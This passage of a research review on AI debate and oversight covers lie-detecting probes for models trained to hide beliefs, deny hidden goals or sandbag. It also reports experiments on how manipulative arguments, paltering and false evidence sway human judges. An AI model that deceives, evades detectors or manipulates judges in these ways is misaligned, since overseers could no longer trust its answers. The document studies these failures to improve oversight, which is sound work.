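They therefore trained 13 models of their own, covering seven hidden beliefs or behaviours. One type believed that its user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The belief appeared openly in its written reasoning and affected tasks that didn't mention it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine form, "allée". The researchers kept only lies whose reasoning contained clear evidence of the hidden belief.

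They also tested the detectors on 31 openly available models that had merely received instructions to lie about trivia. On those lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The results on the trained liars were much worse for every detector that did not read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained liars | AUROC, instructed → trained liars |
|---|---:|---:|
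| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. The earlier figure of about 56% for a person comparing one liar with one honest speaker is the same measure. Both probes beat that figure, with 75%, even though a fixed cut-off made the Apollo probe almost useless.

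The detector that read the reasoning did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

### Why 0.82 does not justify confidence

Cooney and colleagues advise against using any of these detectors to make high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that a model is at least 95% likely not to have a certain goal. Suppose half of all models had the goal and denied it, and a detector was right 82% of the time both for those models and for the rest. A verdict of "honest" would then be right only 82% of the time.

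Even 0.82 is probably too high, because the researchers selected lies that were visible in the model's reasoning and tested a detector that reads that reasoning. A model needn't reveal its lies there. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites evidence that models can produce an innocent-looking chain of thought while doing other reasoning they don't write down. It also warns that probes learn accidental features of their training examples that other lies may not share.

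The trained liars are also an imperfect stand-in for a model that learned to lie by itself. The researchers made them by recording models that were instructed to hide something, then training copies on the edited recordings without the instructions. All 13 liars came from two closely related models. Cooney and colleagues still think the detectors could be useful alongside other methods of examining a model, where a moderately reliable warning can prompt a closer look.

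### Better probes and their limits

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later obtained much better results on some of the same models. They built a collection of 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the final reply contained a statement that the model had reason to believe false. They trained probes that combine activations from many words and several layers, and tested them on AISI's seven types of hidden belief and one type they had created.

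The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight types and just above 0.80 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender. It was only 0.63 for the eighth, a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they showed the model an example of its own behaviour.

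One demonstration shows why a judge who reads only text can fail. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. One denial was true and the other was false, but without the reasoning the two conversations had the same structure. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, although no reader could have done so from the denials alone.

The probes' special architecture may not fully explain their performance. A much simpler measure is how strongly the model favoured the word that would admit the lie over the word that would deny it. This did about as well on the eight types, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe. The tests also included only lies that a reader of the reasoning had flagged, so they share some of the selection problem in AISI's study.

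The probes depend on what the model believes at the moment it answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers only. The probe caught nearly all of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but almost none of its similar denials to customers with free accounts. The researchers suggest that the model behaved as a different character with free-account customers, one that did not believe it had the goal.

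This matters for debate because a debater assigned the wrong answer is also playing a part. Its internal activity might resemble that of a liar, an actor or a sincere believer, and experiments on denials and factual questions can't show which. Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed their probes to find false statements, not misleading use of true ones, so the probes could miss an advocate who quotes selectively.

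An advocate that is sincerely wrong could also go undetected. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their programming model's convincing errors, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Perhaps their model had no internal sign of dishonesty.

If developers reward an advocate during training for getting past a detector, the selection argument applies to the detector as well as to the judge. AISI's study measured its detectors' accuracy only on lying models that had not been trained to evade them. If developers instead use the detector only on finished models, but discard every model that fails and train another, they will still be selecting for models that pass, though more slowly.

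## Misleading arguments that sway human judges

A dishonest advocate can win without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention, writing more than the judge can check, or sounding like an expert. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how much these tactics shift people's opinions and verdicts.

### Misleading with true statements

Suppose a ring has disappeared from a house. The niece took it, but an AI advocate has to persuade the judge that the gardener did. The niece had debts and spent ten minutes alone upstairs. The gardener had a key and had quarrelled with the owner that morning.

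The advocate can frame the case by describing the key and the quarrel and leaving out the ten minutes upstairs. Every sentence is true, but a judge who hasn't seen the evidence can't tell what is missing. Speaking first may also help the advocate, because a judge who hears about the quarrel at the start may settle on the gardener and treat the niece's debts as a side issue. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for later judgments to stay close to the first information received.

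A long argument can look well supported just because it is long. It can also contain more claims than the judge has time to check, and truth bias makes the judge likely to accept the unchecked ones. Jargon can make a weak case sound professional. "The gardener had proximate access and demonstrable animus" means no more than "the gardener had a key and a grudge", but it may make the advocate seem more competent. Hartwig and Bond found that seeming competent was the impression most closely linked to being believed.

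Fluent writing can compensate for errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. A friendly manner seems to have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question.

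Neither study asked people to choose between two advocates. Debaters built from the same model would probably write about equally well, which should cancel out much of the effect of fluency in a debate, though not in consultancy.

### Four manipulations in 68 debates

The most direct test of these tactics on people judging debates comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known solutions and paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often suspected. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and their instructions told them not to invent facts. The judges had not read the story. They saw a debate in three stages:

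1. Each debater described the case, choosing facts that favoured its side but not yet accusing anyone.
2. Each debater accused its suspect and explained the evidence.
3. Each debater replied to the other.

The researchers first produced an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's argument and reply to include one of four manipulations. The anchoring version changed where facts from the opening appeared in the argument. The verbosity version made the argument longer and added a supporting reason. The jargon version used technical or legal-sounding language. The fallacy version used faulty reasoning, such as assuming that one event caused another because it came first.

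Each manipulation appeared on the right side in some debates and on the wrong side in others, with two versions of each. That made

4 stories × (1 ordinary debate + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

The researchers analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. On average, a manipulation moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues calculated this as

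shift = ½ × [P(A wins when A is manipulated) − P(A wins when B is manipulated)]

where A and B are the two sides. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

A shift of 8.6 points is enough to cancel the six-point advantage over guessing that a judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.2 has when choosing between two speakers. On the bell curve, it is worth about 0.22, so if only the dishonest debater used the manipulation, the judge would be right with probability

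Φ(0.14 − 0.22) = Φ(−0.08) ≈ 0.47

The experiment can't show which manipulation works best. All four estimates favoured the manipulated side, but none was statistically significant alone.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

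At most 80 people judged debates with any one manipulation, so the intervals are wide. The figure for verbosity may include a reasonable response to the extra reason as well as a preference for length.

The average shift of 8.6 points probably overstates the usual effect of tactics such as jargon and verbosity, because Liu and colleagues tested the debates on six AI models before showing them to people. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. The figure may be a better estimate for a debater that has learned from an AI judge which arguments succeed, although they told their debaters which tactics to use and didn't train them.

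A second feature of the design may have made the manipulations look stronger. When the researchers rewrote one side, they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent's reply answered the original argument and couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. An opponent that noticed the manipulation and objected to it might reduce its effect, if the judge accepted the objection.

### Who spoke first

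Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. This 22-point difference associated with speaking order was slightly larger than the 17-point difference from switching which side used an average manipulation. Judges also chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

Differences between the stories, as well as speaking order, may explain the accuracy gap. The culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. If the first two mysteries were easier, judges would have been more accurate on them in either order. The first speaker won most verdicts in both pairs of stories (63% and 59%), which supports an effect of order, but four stories are too few to settle the question. A better test would be to show the same debate to some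 judges in one order and to others in the reverse order. Developers could also do this when collecting verdicts, so that neither side benefits from the order on average, though it could still sway individual judges.

The same figures imply that the judges were right about 52% of the time overall. These were hard cases, because the innocent suspect in each story was the one the most readers had mistaken for the culprit. Still, the result shows that two opposing arguments based on the same true facts can leave a judge close to guessing.

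### Noticing the manipulation

Only 30% of the judges who saw a manipulated debate identified which side had used the manipulation, and 11% identified its type. Those who identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Noticing a manipulation might help a judge resist it, or judges who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call its arguments biased. Either is possible because the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, to avoid alerting judges beforehand. An experiment that warned some judges in advance would separate the two explanations. It would also need to measure how often warned judges rejected good arguments, because the earlier research on suspicion found that warnings about lies mostly changed people's response bias.

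Focusing on physical evidence might help judges more. Of the 242 who gave written reasons, those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. In the missing-ring case, this would mean giving more weight to a fingerprint on the jewellery box than to the gardener's quarrel. An advocate can find a motive for nearly anybody but has fewer ways to explain a physical trace.

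That 31-point gap is only an association. Some of the stories may have had clearer physical clues than others, and people who looked for such clues may have been better at solving mysteries anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges' attention to evidence makes them more accurate. Judges would need to be told what kind of evidence suits the question, since a dispute about a proof or a policy has no physical clues such as fingerprints.

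### More claims than a person can check

A longer argument can be more persuasive because of what it contains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

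Already having an opinion gave people limited protection against persuasion. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

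The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited one group of AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against an AI system.

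This finding fits earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), where the number of facts a model supplied mattered more than its size or whether it tailored its message to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations and found that the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of .05). Listeners' sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

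The comparison between groups doesn't prove that extra claims caused the persuasion, and the speed limit changed length and timing together. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. Listeners might also treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, an advocate could persuade them by padding its argument, even if no single claim was persuasive.

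These results don't directly show that a judge would make errors, because policy proposals have no agreed right answer and no opponent disputed what the persuader wrote. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. But this fading would help little in debate, where the judge normally decides straight after reading. Waiting might weaken the effect of a misleading argument, but it might weaken the effect of a sound one just as much.

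### People respond to evidence, but the evidence may be false

There is a serious argument that these worries are exaggerated. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence. If AI makes arguments easy for everyone to produce, the side with the better evidence should win more often. But this argument depends on the evidence being real, and a person reading a conversation may not be able to tell whether it is.

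*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth has this advantage. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, such as the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. Each participant then discussed the theory with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and learned only afterwards whether the system had misled them.

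The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model was free to invent evidence, it moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by roughly two-thirds when it argued for the theories, but hardly changed its effect when it argued against them.

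Part of that drop came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory accurately, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Truth then had an advantage of only about three points over falsehood, with a 95% interval from almost zero to six.

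Accurate claims could still mislead. Costello and colleagues looked at conversations in which the model argued for a theory. In the quarter where its claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the unrestricted model and 11.5 with the standard one. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately might find no errors.

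Newer models were often more persuasive and much less accurate. In the fourth experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed four models to invent evidence. Three of them raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. Making more false claims was evidently not what made a model convincing. Of the three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect (23.2 points) and the lowest share of false claims (41%). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest effect (16.1 points), although 89% of its claims were false.

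When instructed to support the theory, the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build a model that resists instructions to mislead. But a judge can't assume that a model will resist them when the debate is meant to test whether it is honest.

### When truth should have an advantage

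A simple calculation shows why accuracy and selection both matter. Suppose 20 facts bear on a question, and each has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, independently of the others. On average, 14 favour the right answer and 6 the wrong one. A single advocate may state only true facts, and tries to fill a fixed amount of space with those that support its answer.

| Supporting facts needed | Chance that enough favour the right answer | Chance that enough favour the wrong answer | Judge's confidence after seeing them |
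|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | nearly 100% | 76% | 57% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the judge began undecided and knows how the advocate chooses its facts. Five true facts should hardly move such a judge, because an advocate for the wrong answer could usually find five as well. Ten should move the judge a great deal. If the advocate can invent facts without being caught, it can always produce ten, so the judge learns nothing from the list. A longer argument therefore helps the judge find the truth only when somebody can stop the advocate from inventing facts. Real facts differ in importance and often depend on each other, so an actual judge would find the list harder to interpret.

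People in these experiments didn't seem to discount the evidence in this way. They responded to claims that looked like facts, which would be sensible if they could trust the source. The reply about gullibility is right that people respond to evidence, but a dishonest advocate exploits that willingness.

Truth had some advantages even without a check on the evidence. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. This may help a judge who starts with a firm wrong opinion, but a much smaller shift can decide an undecided judge's verdict.

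The advantage was clearest in what people would share publicly. After a model argued against a theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 points. When models were told to argue for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with each of the three models that usually complied, and fell by about 21 points with GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might spread something false. A judge who had to justify a verdict in public might take similar care, though the experiment didn't test this.

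Corrections worked well too. In the first experiment, the misled participants had a second conversation with an AI, which told them that the first had deceived them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came with the researchers' authority, and the first model had no chance to answer it. In a debate, the dishonest advocate can dispute the correction, and the judge has to decide which to believe.

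## What an opposing debater adds

A judge who hears only one advocate has to decide whether to trust it, which people do badly. With an opponent, the judge can compare claims instead. In the missing-ring case, the other debater will mention that the niece spent ten minutes alone upstairs, so the judge doesn't have to sense that the gardener's accuser is hiding something. The opponent has a reason to look for such facts, since it wins only if the judge rejects the other side's answer.

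For this to work, the opponent has to find the flaw in the false case and show it to the judge, and the judge has to recognise that the objection is sound. If any of these steps fails, the judge is left with impressions. Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. All three then succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. In the remaining debates, suppose the judge is right 56% of the time, the figure calculated earlier for choosing between a liar and an honest speaker. Overall accuracy would be

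0.51 + 0.49 × 0.56 ≈ 0.78

With 95% success at each step, it would be about 94%. These success rates are invented, and the calculation ignores that a judge may also accept bogus objections from the dishonest side.

### Arguments written in advance

Early experiments with human judges found no benefit from opposing arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts and wrote short arguments for the answers they were given, supported by up to three excerpts. Writers earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents each time a judge chose a right one, because wrong answers are harder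 to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the story on the screen. They answered some questions with only the story, some with excerpts for both answers as well, and some with the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.5–70% with the story alone, rose to 72–74% with the excerpts, and was no higher, at 68–72%, when the arguments were added.

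Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length. In a survey of 91 judges, almost a quarter said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

The writers had argued independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this explained the result by hiring writers to add a counter-argument to each argument. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot. They had five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. They were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% with the arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 75% and 18% with only the excerpts. The difference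 was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to decline if unsure.

This may be because the judges already had the story and the most relevant excerpts, which left the arguments little to add. Poor writing is a weaker explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. These experiments also didn't include a lone advocate, so they can't show whether an opponent protects a judge from one.

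### Live debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but hid the stories from the judges. Nineteen people from New York University took part as debaters and judges, including 12 members of its debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations as genuine. After each round, the judge assigned a probability to each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

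S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge who gave the right answer 100% would score 0, one who gave it 50% would score −1, and one who gave it 10% would score about −3.3. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round was unlikely to help.

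Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous, so the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who assigned each answer a 50% probability and stopped at once would have scored about −1, which is better than the average for judges who questioned a lone consultant.

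In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Mistakes in debates had other causes, and one mistake could have several. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

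The ten-point advantage is only moderately strong evidence that an opposing debater helps. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and that calculation treated every session as independent, although the same few people took part repeatedly. Consultancy sessions also began four months after the debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also worse than humans at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 60% of the time when a human consultant did. This left little room for an opponent to improve the judges' accuracy.

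In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each argument and had a copy of the model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. They trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with each other and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, again without seeing the stories. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

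The mistakes resembled those in Michael's experiment. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. That suggests better debaters would help, and further tests with AI judges supported this. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. However, Khan and colleagues made their debaters persuasive by having models select or revise drafts. They did not train them on a judge's verdicts, which can teach a model to exploit the judge.

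### Whether the replies matter

A debate gives the judge a case for each answer and lets each side attack the other's case. Hearing a case for each answer could explain most of debate's advantage over consultancy.

Comparing a liar with an honest speaker adds little when the judge's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.2, but it adds more when sensitivity is higher. Michael's judges rejected the answers of 60% of dishonest human consultants. If half the consultants were dishonest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that the judges also rejected about 12% of the honest ones. Therefore

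d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.12) ≈ 0.25 + 1.18 = 1.43

A judge with that sensitivity who compared one honest and one dishonest speaker would be right with probability

Φ(1.43/√2) ≈ 0.84

This matches the accuracy Michael and colleagues observed in debates. The same calculation for Khan's experiment, starting from 78% in consultancy, predicts at least 86%, and the actual figure was 88%. The judges could have gained this much from hearing both cases, even if the debaters had never replied to each other. Part of the gain would come from removing truth bias, since Michael's judges were clearly inclined to believe the consultant (c ≈ 0.46).

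Replies may still be useful. The calculation assumes that a judge learns as much from each debater as from a consultant, although each debater had only half as much space. Attacks on the other side's case may have made up for the lost space.

A better test is to compare the accuracy of judges who see a full debate with that of judges who see separate arguments for both answers, with no replies. Arnesen and colleagues included the version without replies, called double consultancy, in their 2024 experiments with an AI judge, and it was the strongest alternative to debate that they tried. Experiments with human judges need the same comparison, because a developer could save time and money by leaving out the replies if they add nothing.

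### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject many people have views about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which cited sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

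| Judges | Accuracy in debate, before → after | Accuracy in consultancy, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After the sessions, judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The lead was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, for sceptical ones. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, and the leads differed because the groups responded differently to a lone consultant.

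Consultants misled mainstream judges more easily than sceptical ones. When judges began with the right verdict and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept their verdict in 39.5% of 76 sessions, and sceptical judges in 60.9% of 64. Sceptical people may be warier of a confident adviser, but the experiment didn't test this, and both samples are small.

Debate was better at protecting right opinions than at correcting firm wrong ones. Among judges who began highly confident in a right verdict, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Among those who began highly confident in a wrong verdict, 33% changed it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Irving and Askell had feared that a biased judge might refuse to listen to objections to a misleading argument. These results suggest that two-thirds of confident but mistaken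 judges will keep their opinion even after hearing the other side.

A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Across the two topics, debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

### Simply trusting the model

A judge who always believed the consultant in these experiments would be right only half the time. In open consultancy, a baseline closer to ordinary use, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and trusting the consultant may work well.

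*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used it in two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers told them that the model, a version of GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone could chat with the model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers.

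People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant overall. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so a person who copied its answers would have done at least as well as either group.

More encouragingly, the longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that when the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. However, they moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no significant sign that the arguments helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments may mainly have made people more sceptical of the model, much as a warning about lies makes judges more suspicious.

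In the main experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. One person who accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

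This illustrates the problem an opponent is meant to solve, although it wasn't a debate. People failed to find the contrary evidence and took its absence as support. GPT-4's suggested research questions were a weak substitute for an opponent. On problems the model had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The successful debate experiments look less impressive when compared with open consultancy. When GPT-4-Turbo could read the stories in Khan's experiment, it chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. Accepting the answer of a cooperative copy of the model would therefore have been more accurate than relying on the judges of debates, who were right 88% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy.

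Debate could be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate on average, because a judge who always accepts the model's answer never catches its mistakes. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions the model gets wrong when it is free to choose its answer. A method that corrected many of those answers but led judges to reject a few correct ones could be useful even if average accuracy stayed the same.

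### Why the results differ

The experiments gave judges different amounts of evidence and compared debate with different alternatives.

| Experiment | People taking part | Evidence open to the judge | Accuracy without an opponent | Accuracy with opposing arguments |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | Story for 90 seconds, and excerpts | 72–74% (excerpts only) | 68–72% |
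| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Story for five minutes, and excerpts | 75% (excerpts only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 | Debaters' quotations | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Debaters' quotations | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | 68 | Sources cited by the AI systems | 60% (consultancy) | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 | Conversation with the model | 69% (conversation only) | 73% |

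Information asymmetry probably explains much of the pattern. When the story is hidden, the judge learns something new from every genuine quotation, and an opponent can supply the passage that a dishonest advocate left out. When the judge can search the story, the opponent has less to reveal. Experiments with AI judges are consistent with this explanation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. Debate's advantage was weak or absent on tasks where the judge could see all the information, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

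The number of turns is a less convincing explanation. Adding counter-arguments did not help Parrish's judges, and AI judges in Khan's experiments were most accurate after one or two rounds. Still, a minimum length might have helped the judges in Michael's study who stopped after one round.

Tests can also underestimate debate's advantage when the debaters are weak models, such as GPT-4 in Michael's experiment, because these models are bad at both telling lies and exposing them.

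Judges' prior knowledge can raise accuracy without any help from the debaters. This hardly mattered in Michael's experiment, because judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. It may have mattered in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could consult a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's general-knowledge questions, they found people were most accurate when they hadn't consulted the model. Longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model can answer every question they can.

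### When the judge can see the whole problem

Future judges may have all the evidence but be unable to evaluate it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this situation with AI judges, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, then the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic was free to agree, the stronger model never had to argue against its own assessment.

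The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where debate helped, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. This is valuable in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

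Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at the task. Those judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it.

These conditions resemble the steps a debate needs to succeed. The critic must be better than the judge to reliably find flaws the judge has missed, and the judge must check the critic's claims to tell real flaws from invented ones. Elasky and colleagues couldn't show which condition mattered more, because they had only five pairings and both conditions failed together in two of them. The successful pairings were also the most capable.

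Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' performance. This supports the earlier calculation that a second source of claims may matter more than a long exchange. However, the judges were AIs and the problems had checkable solutions. Debaters may also behave differently after training if they know nobody will answer them.

### Why 88% cannot be compared with 54%

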